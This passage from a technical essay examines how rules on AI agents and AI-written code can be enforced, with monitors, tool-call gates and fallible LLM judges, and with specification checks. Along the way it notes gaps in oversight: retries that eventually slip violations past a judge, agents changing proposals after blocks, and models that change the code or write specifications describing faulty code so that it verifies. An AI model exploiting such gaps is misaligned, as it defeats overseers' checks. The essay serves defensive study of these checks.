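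Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who writes an undecidable rule state the acceptable error rate for a given use and kind of attacker. They also warn that blocking an output can do harm, because it might have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed.

### Accepting only restricted programs or proved ones

A check can enforce an undecidable property if it also rejects some programs that have the property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), use the example of a rule that a program must eventually stop. One sound check accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the check can try every possible input. It wrongly rejects a program that needs 101 steps. Every sound check for this rule must reject some programs that do stop, but the designer has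 some choice over which ones.

Another option is to restrict the programming language. If its only loop is "for each line of the report", every program stops after a number of steps that the shop can calculate in advance. The shop can then run the late-order program on this week's report with payments switched off, and look for duplicates in the list of payments it would have made. This gives an exact answer for one report, whereas a proof covers every possible report. The restriction has to limit what programs can compute. Requiring the assistant to put its program in a JSON field would change only the format, so the question would remain undecidable.

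Proof-carrying code works because a checker can always decide whether a proof is valid, even though it can't decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The checker therefore enforces the rule "the program comes with a valid proof" exactly, and any program it accepts has the property that the proof establishes. It rejects a safe program if the program's producer can't find a proof.

Whichever sound proof system the shop chooses, some safe programs will have no proof of safety in it. If every safe program had one, an algorithm could run a program to look for a violation while also searching through every possible proof of its safety. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would make the property decidable, and it isn't. This rarely matters to the shop, which needs only one program that does the job and has a proof. If the first version is too hard to prove safe, the assistant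 can usually write another.

### Checking actions instead of text

The shop could also run an unproved program under a monitor, which checks each action just before the program performs it. To enforce "never pay the same order twice", the monitor keeps a list of paid orders and checks each new payment against the list. It enforces the rule exactly, because it stops the program whenever it is about to pay an order a second time and never interferes otherwise.

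No check of the program's text can be exact for this rule, because it would have to predict everything the program might do on every possible report. The monitor only has to detect a forbidden action when the program is about to perform it, so it never has to determine in advance whether a second payment will occur, even if the program runs forever without making one. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden.

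However, like a UNIQUE constraint, a monitor may interrupt the late-order program partway through its payments. Hamlen and colleagues note that violations can be easier to recover from when a check finds them before the program runs. Monitoring also usually slows the program down.

A monitor can guarantee that a rule is followed only if it observes every relevant action and can stop it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, where the monitor has to cover every way of sending a message. The program also must not be able to change the monitor's records. The shop can meet these conditions more easily if its agents have only one way to make a payment.

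Monitoring doesn't help if the forbidden action is delivering a forbidden text. Suppose an agent may email programs to a supplier only if they would never delete the supplier's files. A monitor can block the email, but to apply the rule it has to determine whether the attached program would ever delete a file, which is undecidable. A monitor on the supplier's computer could exactly enforce a rule against deleting files, because it could block each deletion when the program attempted it.

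### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation occurs after a finite number of actions and cannot be undone by later ones. "Never pay the same order twice" is a safety property because no later action can change the fact that the second payment took place.

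This limit exists because a monitor can observe only what a program has done so far in the current run. If a violation never becomes definite, the monitor never has conclusive grounds to stop the program.

Suppose the shop has a rule that it must eventually send a confirmation email for every refund. Ben gets his refund but no email. However long he waits, the shop hasn't broken the rule, because it could still send the email later. The rule is therefore not a safety property. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule that allows no new refund until the shop has confirmed the last one. But an agent could still issue one refund and then do nothing more. Schneider describes the same problem with a seller who has received a payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

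A deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because a missing email becomes a definite violation after, say, 24 hours. A monitor that can only stop the agent still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped. The monitor could enforce a deadline of 24 program steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps. To meet a deadline in hours, the shop needs a program that sends the missing emails itself.

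Some rules can't be enforced by monitoring because checking them requires comparing different runs, and a monitor observes only one. For example, whether an agent's message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

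If several monitors each enforce one safety property, together they enforce all of those properties, so the shop can write and test its rules separately.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. When an agent proposes a refund, an edit automaton can report that the refund has gone through while holding it back. When the agent proposes the confirmation email, the automaton releases the refund and then the email. If the agent never proposes the email, the automaton never releases the refund. It therefore enforces the rule that a confirmation email must follow every refund, which a monitor that can only stop programs can't do. Databases similarly hold back a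 transaction's changes until it commits.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a class of rules they call renewal properties, if an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions obeys the rule and the rule allows doing nothing. An infinite sequence obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The automaton can release the actions it has held back whenever the sequence so far obeys the rule. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the confirmation rule if one email can confirm all earlier refunds.

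If each refund needs its own email, the rule may no longer be a renewal property. Consider this endless sequence:

refund 1, refund 2, email 1, refund 3, email 2, refund 4, email 3, …

Every refund gets its email, so the whole sequence obeys the rule. But after the first action, at least one refund is always waiting for an email. The automaton can never safely release everything, so it holds the refunds back forever. This happens because it must preserve the original order of the actions. If the order doesn't matter to the shop, the automaton can release each refund together with its email.

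Delaying an action also works only if the agent can continue without the action's real result. Suppose the agent emails Ana to ask which lamp is broken and needs her reply to choose the refund. The automaton can't hold back the email and report it as sent, because Ana would never answer.

### Checks before irreversible tool calls

Many agents call tools whose effects are immediate and permanent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that allow or block each call before it takes effect. After blocking a call, a gate can let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors stop the whole program.

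Ray's first theorem covers rules that at least one sequence of actions can satisfy. A gate can enforce such a rule exactly if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise every sequence that hasn't broken it. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a fixed set of states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, which can include one for each customer.

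If a rule meets both conditions, the gate keeps track of the sequence so far and blocks any action that would break the rule. The confirmation rule shows why a rule must be a safety property to be enforced this way. An exact gate has to allow a refund because the agent may still send the confirmation email afterward. If the agent never sends it, the rule is broken and the gate can't take the money back.

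The same argument applies to any rule that isn't a safety property. Such a rule has at least one forbidden sequence in which every finite beginning could still be continued into a permitted sequence. An exact gate has to allow each step of that forbidden sequence, so it allows the whole violation. Ray shows that letting the gate substitute a different action or make random choices doesn't extend the range of rules it can enforce. An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule only because it can delay the refund.

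A daily cap on refunds to each customer meets both of Ray's conditions. Suppose the shop sets the cap at $80 and sends larger refunds to an employee. For each customer and day, the gate keeps a total s, which starts at zero. It allows a refund of a dollars exactly when

s + a ≤ 80

and then adds a to s. Any violation would show at the refund that took the total above $80, and the gate blocks that refund before the shop pays it. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could choose the date could avoid the cap. The gate also has to read and update the total in one protected transaction, so that two agents can't use the same $80.

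A gate can enforce a set of rules even if no one can predict all their effects. For example, the shop might want to know whether its rules can ever block anything, since a set that never does probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that this question is undecidable for a rule language with two counters that can go up or down and that rules can compare with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any program, so answering the question would require solving the halting problem.

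Ray also describes a restricted rule language for which the question is decidable. Its counters can only go up, and rules can compare each counter only with fixed numbers. An algorithm analysing the daily cap can treat all totals above $80 alike, because they all break the rule. It also needs to consider only one customer, because the rule never compares customers. The language can still express rules that are useful for many agents, such as spending caps, a requirement to log in before opening a file, and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws permission. The analysis may take a long time in the worst case, but applying the rules to each call is fast.

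The theorem assumes that the gate has correct information about every fact the rule depends on. The shop can calculate a refund total exactly, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal data may require a fallible judge to recognise such data.

The shop adds the daily cap to its refund system. The cap can block the double refund for Ana's broken lamp, which the database's per-order limit allowed. If both of her reports reach agents on Monday, the second $50 would bring the day's total to $100, so the gate blocks it and an employee notices the duplicate. But if the second report reaches an agent on Tuesday, the day's total has reset to zero, so the gate correctly allows another $50 and Ana receives $100 for one broken lamp.

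## Rules that only a fallible judge can check

The shop's next rule is that the customer's email must support the reason in the refund record. If Ben writes only "Please refund order 9", a record with the reason "damaged" breaks this rule. A search for the word "damaged" would be a poor check, because another customer might write that a lamp "arrived in pieces". The check requires reading the email, and the shop can use a second model as a judge to avoid paying a person to read every one.

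### Semantic integrity constraints

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, extend database constraints to rules of this kind. Their design is for databases whose queries can include instructions to a language model. The main example is a query over hospital records, with one row per patient:

1. A model rewrites each date of birth as YYYY-MM-DD, and ordinary SQL calculates the age.
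2. A model copies the physical exam, the lab results and the medical history out of the patient's record.
3. A model summarises the medical history.
4. A model selects the patients who probably have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

The author of the query attaches conditions to these steps with the keyword ASSERT. One of them keeps test results out of the summary:

```
ASSERT med_hist_sum EXCLUDES p'test results'
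RETRY 1 CONTINUE ON FAIL
```

The letter p marks text that a model has to interpret. RETRY 1 tells the system to write the summary once more if the condition fails. If the new summary also fails, the outcome depends on the failure mode. CONTINUE keeps the row and flags it, IGNORE drops it and anything that depends on it, and ABORT cancels the whole query. Ordinary constraints have no equivalent of CONTINUE, because the database rejects any row that violates them.

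Lee and colleagues divide the conditions into six classes:

| Class | What it requires | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | a permitted type, format, range or length | a program |
| Inclusion and exclusion | certain content is present or absent | a program for fixed strings and patterns, a model for topics or tone |
| Grounding | the output agrees with its source | a program for copied text, a model for summaries |
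| Soundness | the reasoning has true premises and valid steps | a model |
| Relevance | the output does what the instruction asked | a model |
| Assertions | any other condition | depends on the condition |

A program can check a copied lab result by searching for it in the patient's record, but a summary uses new words, so a model has to judge whether the summary agrees with the record. To check soundness, the model that selects sepsis patients must also write down its reasoning so that a judge can examine the premises and each step.

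Lee and colleagues call the program's checks deterministic and the model's checks stochastic. They measure a check's reliability by its precision, the share of flagged outputs that really violate the condition, and its recall, the share of violations that it flags. Both are 100% for a deterministic check, but only for the condition as written. The date condition accepts impossible dates such as 31 February. It also accepts both 1980-03-04 and 1980-04-03, so it can't detect when a model misreads "03/04/1980". For a stochastic check, people have to label a sample of outputs to estimate precision and recall.

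The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. Lee and colleagues wrote in the first version, from March 2025, that they were building the grounding conditions into VectraFlow, their data-processing system. *VectraFlow* (2026) describes that system's filters, joins and other operations that use a model. Brown University's VectraFlow project page lists three papers from 2026, but none of their titles suggests an evaluation of the constraints. The available evidence is therefore about judges in other settings.

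### What changes when a judge replaces a check

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, and in 200 of them the email doesn't support the reason in the record. The judge misses 10% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

| | Judge allows | Judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Email supports the reason | 9,310 | 490 |
| Email doesn't support it | 20 | 180 |

The judge is useful because it reduces the share of paid refunds that are bad from 2% to 0.2%. But it is neither sound nor permissive, and only 27% of its 670 blocks are correct. Good requests outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false blocks produces more wrong blocks than correct ones.

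*HALLMARK* (2026) calculates the same effect for models that look for invented citations, also assuming that 2% of citations are invented. Between one in six and one in ten flags from the most precise models would be correct, compared with about one in 35 to 39 from some open-weight models.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Many judges can give a score instead of a yes or no, and the shop then chooses which scores lead to a block. Suppose the judge sorts the requests into three groups:

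| Judge's suspicion | Share of unsupported requests | Share of supported requests |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 10% | 95% |

Blocking the high and medium groups gives the results above. The shop has other options:

| Requests blocked | Bad refunds paid | Good refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High only | 60 | 98 |
| High and medium | 20 | 490 |
| High, medium and a random half of low | 10 | 5,145 |
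| All | 0 | 9,800 |

Ray uses a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to identify the best possible trade-off. For any limit on the miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks starts with the requests that have the highest ratio

P(information | violation) / P(information | permitted)

where "information" is everything the rule can use. The ratio is 70 for the high group, 5 for the medium group and about 0.1 for the low group. If blocking a whole group would exceed what the limit requires, the rule blocks a random part of it, as in the third row. No other rule based on the same information does better, and neither does any combination of judges that use only that information.

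New information, such as a photo of the broken lamp, can improve the trade-off. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that, in tests on seven benchmarks, the information a judge received mattered more than the choice among three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. The shop should therefore give its judge the whole email before it pays for a more expensive model.

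### What calibration certifies

In practice the shop doesn't know these percentages and has to estimate them from examples. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control to choose the threshold. Suppose an employee has confirmed that n past requests were unsupported, and a threshold misses m of them. The method accepts the threshold if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the target miss rate

The added 1 counts the next violation as a miss. With 200 confirmed violations and a target of 10%, the judge can miss at most 19 at the chosen threshold.

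The chance that the judge allows the next violation is then at most 10%. This guarantee holds for any judge, however poor, but only if future violations resemble the confirmed ones, as if all had come from the same shuffled pile. It can fail if the shop starts selling a new kind of product or customers begin to write differently. The 10% limit also applies to the average over all the samples the shop might have drawn, so a threshold set from an unlucky sample can allow more than 10% of violations.

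The guarantee doesn't limit false blocks. A threshold that blocks everything always satisfies it, and this happened in Ray's experiments. Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, using half of the instructions at a time. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. The sample size alone explains this, because 17 or 18 violations are too few to certify a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted instructions.

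Tasks with many actions need more data. To keep the chance of any violation in a task of H actions below δ, Ray sets the target for each action at δ/H. For ten payments and a 5% limit, the target is 0.5% per payment. Meeting it requires at least 199 confirmed violations and a threshold that catches all of them. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing by H, but the shop then needs past tasks that resemble future ones.

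### How blocking changes the agent's next proposal

When a judge blocks an action, the agent may propose a different one, so the judge's decisions affect which actions it has to assess later. Ray proves that records of an agent working without a judge can't show how costly the judge will be.

The proof compares two agents that each propose two actions. Suppose 10% of first proposals are violations, and the judge can't distinguish them from permitted ones. If the first action goes ahead, both agents always propose a permitted second action, so their records look identical without a judge. If the first action is blocked, agent A still always proposes a permitted second action, but 10% of agent B's second proposals are violations. To prevent every violation, the system must block both agents' first actions and agent B's second. On average, it blocks 0.9 permitted actions for agent A and 1.8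 for agent B. The shop can find out which agent it has only by running it with the judge on. Violations that follow a block may also differ from those used for calibration, which would invalidate the guarantee.

Retries make a fallible judge more likely to accept a violation eventually, whereas a sound check never accepts one, however often the agent tries. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each unsupported record, an assistant that writes three such records has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one accepted. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that generate answers until a judge accepts one. As the number of attempts grows, the share of these systems' final answers that are correct approaches the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts, and more attempts can't raise it further.

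Feedback from a judge can also damage good answers. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using advice from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect, and the final answers were worse than the originals. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a repair system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as free of errors.

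### How often judges are wrong about support

The largest recent measurement uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with source documents and human labels. Its main score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reported 79.5% for its own system, level with the best published result. The system's scores ranged from 60% on one dataset to 91% on another.

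Two commercial judges, tested separately, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At these rates, the shop would pay 66 of the 200 bad refunds and block 1,078 good ones. Refund emails are shorter than many of the test documents, so the shop's results might be better.

Other judges err in the opposite direction, by rejecting supported claims. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight judges 624 claims with cited web pages, after altering many of the claims to make them false. The judges caught about 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, but individual judges rejected 18% to 47% of the supported ones. Under their strict instructions, any claim they couldn't verify counted as unsupported. All the claims came from a single report written for the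 test. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their scores for factual support could have been due to chance.

The most favourable result comes from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), in which three judges agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of claims. Gemini-3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that this annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 flagged 45. Agreement with another annotator was lower, partly because GPT-5.2 rejected 12 borderline claims that this person accepted.

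Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as support. Labels can also be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a human review of 25 apparent false alarms, which found that none were actually false alarms. Most of the flagged answers either contained an error other than the one the label covered or were mislabeled. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), by contrast, people confirmed 97% of an automatic checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

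Running two judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two automatic methods to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One method flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. The true rate could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

### Whether the judge and the generator err together

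A judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers.

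Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text tasks with 37 open models. Judges from a different model family improved results most, followed by judges from the same family, and then by the model judging its own answers. Stronger models gained less from judging themselves but were more useful as judges of other families. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that better generators' wrong answers are also harder to catch because the reasoning is consistent, whereas weak models often contradict themselves.

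Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges made errors on the same items when choosing the better of two answers. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges based on small open models, ρ was 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between general language models and models built only to answer closed questions with probabilities.

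Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to a group of six frontier models provided more independent information. On one dataset, it also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although a group of only three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, the mixed group had the most accurate vote of any group compared, at 71.3%.

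The voting rule also determines which errors remain. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence against a claim only if two judges agree. Compared with its strictest judge alone, the system's rate of wrongly rejecting supported claims was 2.7 percentage points lower, but its rate of catching unsupported ones was also 2.0 points lower. The overall scores were too close to show which was better.

### Labelling the two kinds of constraint

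Every row in a database satisfies the database's constraints. "Constraint" means something weaker when a judge does the checking, because the judge can accept a summary that breaks the rule.

A type checker can rely on one condition implying another, but the implication may not hold when a model evaluates the conditions. *SemReuse* (2026) tested 24 cases in which people judged that one condition implied another. The model's answers followed the implication exactly only when the two conditions were worded identically. In the median case, 9.3% of the rows that met the first condition failed the second.

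Errors also add up when a query has several such conditions. Lee and colleagues assume that the system checks the relevance of every value a model produces, so the hospital query needs eight judgments per patient. If each judgment has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct output, independently of the others, about a third of the patients whose outputs are all correct will trigger at least one false alarm.

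Lee and colleagues propose that EXPLAIN, the SQL command that shows how a database will carry out a query, should also show which constraints are deterministic and which are stochastic. Their system also flags any row that failed a condition but continued. Violations the judge misses get no flag, so users also need to know its miss rate. Ray recommends reporting the miss and false-block rates at the threshold in use, the examples used for calibration, and whether the agent can see that the system has blocked it. These figures should be stored with the judge's name and version, because they may change when its provider updates the model.

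The shop now requires the assistant to copy the sentence that gives the customer's reason. A program checks that the sentence appears in the email, and the shop records the result as "verified". A judge from a different provider then reads the whole email and decides whether it supports the reason. The shop records this result as "judged", along with the judge's version and latest error rates. If the judge blocks a refund, an employee reads the email, and the assistant doesn't get another attempt.

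Suppose Ben writes about the $60 clock on order 9: "The box was damaged. The clock works, but I don't like it." The assistant copies the first sentence and enters $60 with the reason "damaged". The sentence is in the email, so the program accepts it. The judge, like the assistant, mistakes damage to the box for damage to the clock. The amount is below the daily cap, and the shop refunds $60 for a clock that works.

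## Whether a specification says what its user meant

A valid proof showed that the shop's late-order program met its specification, but the program still paid the wrong customers because the specification only ruled out paying for the same order twice. Such a proof gives no evidence that the specification matches what the shop wanted.

Suppose the shop now asks the assistant for a program that calculates the refund for each damage claim. The owner worries most about overpaying, so the specification is "never refund more than the customer paid". A program that returns $0 for every claim meets this specification, and any verifier will accept the trivial proof, but Ana would get no refund for her broken lamp.

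This specification is too weak because it accepts wrong behaviour. A specification can also be too strong, meaning it rejects correct behaviour. For example, if the shop required every refund to be a multiple of $10, the specification would reject a correct refund of $45.

### Intent formalization

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications a machine can check. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, considers this translation the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code, because models now write more code than people can review and wrong code usually looks right.

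One of Lahiri's examples is the request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Or the user may want to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model typically writes code for the first reading. A specification can settle the question in several ways, which differ in how much they cover:

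| Kind of specification | Example for the second reading | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | the result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input | tests the condition on every run |
| Logical contract | the same condition, written in a language such as Dafny | proves it for every input |
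| Domain-specific language | a complete description of the task | generates the program from it |

A user can start with a few tests for cases where a misunderstanding is likely, and write a fuller specification if more is at stake. Partial specifications can be useful. In one experiment that Lahiri describes, postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

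Whatever form the specification takes, only the user can confirm that it is the right one. Even experts can misjudge a specification they have read. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required that the result contain no repeats and that, for every x,

x in result ⇒ x in a and x in b

The empty list meets both conditions for any two lists. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes this by requiring every common element to appear in the result. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the original specification accepts an empty result, 2 alone, 3 alone, or both numbers, while the repaired one accepts only a list of both numbers, in either order. An automatic test exposed this fault, and across the whole evaluation the same method found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers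 had missed.

### Testing a specification with wrong outputs

The automatic test needs only sample inputs and their correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. For Ana's claim, the correct refund is $50, and altered values might be $0, $49, $51 and $100. The rule "Never refund more than the customer paid" accepts all four altered values because Ana paid $100, while "Refund the price of each broken item" rejects them.

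*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a large collection of Java specifications. Six language models, using 11 prompt designs, and two older tools wrote them for 782 methods. A verifier accepted 14,936 of the outputs, which means only that the code was consistent with the specification. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original method with nothing added. With one combination of model and prompt, the verifier accepted 255 outputs on one benchmark, none of which contained a specification. In another 5.6% of accepted outputs, the model had changed the code.

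To score a specification, Spec-Harness replaces the method's code with a stub that fixes one input and one output. It then asks the verifier to prove either that the specification accepts this pair or that it rejects it. If the verifier can't prove either, the pair doesn't count. The method gives four scores:

| What the test measures | What a low score means |
|---|---|
| whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs | the postcondition is too strong |
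| whether the postcondition rejects altered outputs | the postcondition is too weak |
| whether the precondition accepts valid inputs | the precondition is too strong |
| whether the precondition rejects inputs that make the method fail | the precondition is too weak |

Misu and colleagues illustrate the need for separate scores with a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's specification required the input to lie between "A" and "z" in the standard order of characters, and required a lowercase input to give a capital letter. The verifier accepted it:

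| Input | Correct result | Results the specification allows |
|---|---|---|
| b | B | any capital letter |
| B | b | any character |
| + | + | not covered, because the precondition excludes this input |

The postcondition is too weak and the precondition is too strong, so the writer has to tighten the first and loosen the second. A single score doesn't distinguish these two faults. An older measure, based on how many deliberately damaged versions of the code fail verification, gives this specification 0.36, and removing the faulty precondition raises the score only to 0.39.

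Of the verified specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs, and 40.1% rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. Only 35.6% did both. Houdini, the tool whose specifications the verifier accepted most often, starts with many template conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 94.2% of its specifications, but only 2% met both targets. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. The code then met any postcondition, because no valid input was left on which it could fail.

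Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, show with a simple example that tests of outputs alone can miss this fault. The program receives a whole number x and must return any larger number y:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| none | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
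| none | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| never true | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last specification gets perfect scores for its postcondition, but it applies to no input. Nair and colleagues wrote these examples themselves, so the table doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

They also tested four systems based on GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 tasks in Lean. Between 85% and 96% of the attempts produced a specification that passed the type checker, which shows only that it was well formed. It is unclear how many specifications were right, because the testing software reported its own errors in 357 of the 469 cases that did not pass the behavioural tests.

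Comparing a model's answer with a reference specification is not always reliable either, because the reference may be wrong. In one benchmark, the reference for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it constrains the result only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999.

Spec-Harness has limits too. Its overall verdict matched that of two experienced Java programmers on 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the models that wrote the specifications are now old. Spec-Harness also treats a reference program's outputs as correct, so a high score means that the specification describes that program well, even if the program doesn't do what its user wanted.

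### Specifications for programs that may be wrong

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, reproduced this with 500 correct and 903 incorrect programs that people had written for programming contests. Three models wrote specifications, each from the text of a problem and one program, without being told whether the program was correct. If the specification matches the problem, an incorrect program should fail verification.

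Each model wrote a valid and faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors than the other two but did only slightly better, at 26.0%. Its true figure may be higher, because the automatic classification left many of its more complex specifications unclassified. That classification also agreed only moderately with human judgments, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

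The verifier accepted an incorrect program for 33 of the 903 programs with GPT-5.5, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. In 60% of these cases, the specification described the program's faulty behaviour instead of the required behaviour, and in the rest it was too weak to detect the fault. The shop's late-order program could go wrong in the first way. A model that reads the faulty code might specify a payment of $5 for every order that arrived on time, and the program would meet that specification.

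A faithful specification can also be harder to prove than one that restates the code. In one problem, a diamond of cells grows one layer at a time, and the task is to count the cells after n steps. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 received only the code, it repeated that formula as the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it also received the problem text, it specified the layer-by-layer growth, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula gives the same number. Of all the correct programs, 22.7% passed verification when the models received only the code, compared with 18.5% when they also received the problem text.

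Wang and colleagues compared this approach with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in plain language how each step changes the program's data and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On a smaller set of the same programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the incorrect ones. Verification with GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the incorrect ones. For these problems, verification was only slightly safer and rejected most of the correct programs. HoarePrompt gives no proof, but a proof gives little more assurance if the specification is wrong.

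### Asking the user and correcting the writer

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, prompts the user about cases that are likely to be ambiguous. A model first generates several candidate programs. TiCoder then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ and shows the user a possible result, which the user can accept, reject or leave undefined.

In one example, the user asks for a program that returns the shared elements of two lists. The user confirms that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. The user then rejects TiCoder's next test, in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2], so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The user has settled part of the specification without reading any code or logic.

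In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. For larger programs, producing enough different candidates takes a lot of computation. The method also can't detect a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, because they then give the same result.

Another remedy is to give the writer feedback while it works. Misu and colleagues let three coding agents see Spec-Harness scores and then tested the finished specifications on examples the agents had not seen. The table shows the share of tasks with a verified specification that met both targets for its postcondition:

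| Agent | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% → 75% | 25% → 41% |
| Claude Code | 52% → 62% | 23% → 28% |
| VeriAct | 57% → 63% | 25% → 28% |

Codex's two gains, and Claude Code's gain on the first benchmark, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other three gains could be. Stronger postconditions were harder to prove, and the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed verification on the second benchmark fell from 68% to 45%. Each task also took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long. The scores again relied on a correct reference program. A shop asking for a new program doesn't have one, so the owner would have to supply or confirm the examples.

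Feedback from the verifier alone is less reliable, because when the program is wrong, a model can remove a verification error by changing a good specification to match the faulty code. Wang and colleagues had models first derive the requirements from the problem text, then revise the specification over several rounds in response to the verifier and a judge. The success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.3% for correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% for incorrect ones, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on incorrect programs with the revisions.

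Lahiri also suggests comparing the code, its documentation and the specification with one another, since any mismatch means that at least one of them is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because a specification copied from faulty code will match that code. The shop can reduce this risk by having one model write the specification from the owner's request without seeing the program, but this makes correct programs harder to verify. When Wang and colleagues gave models only the problem text and the names and types of the program's inputs and result, only 9.3% of the correct programs passed verification. Without seeing the loops, the models couldn't write the loop invariants that the proofs needed.

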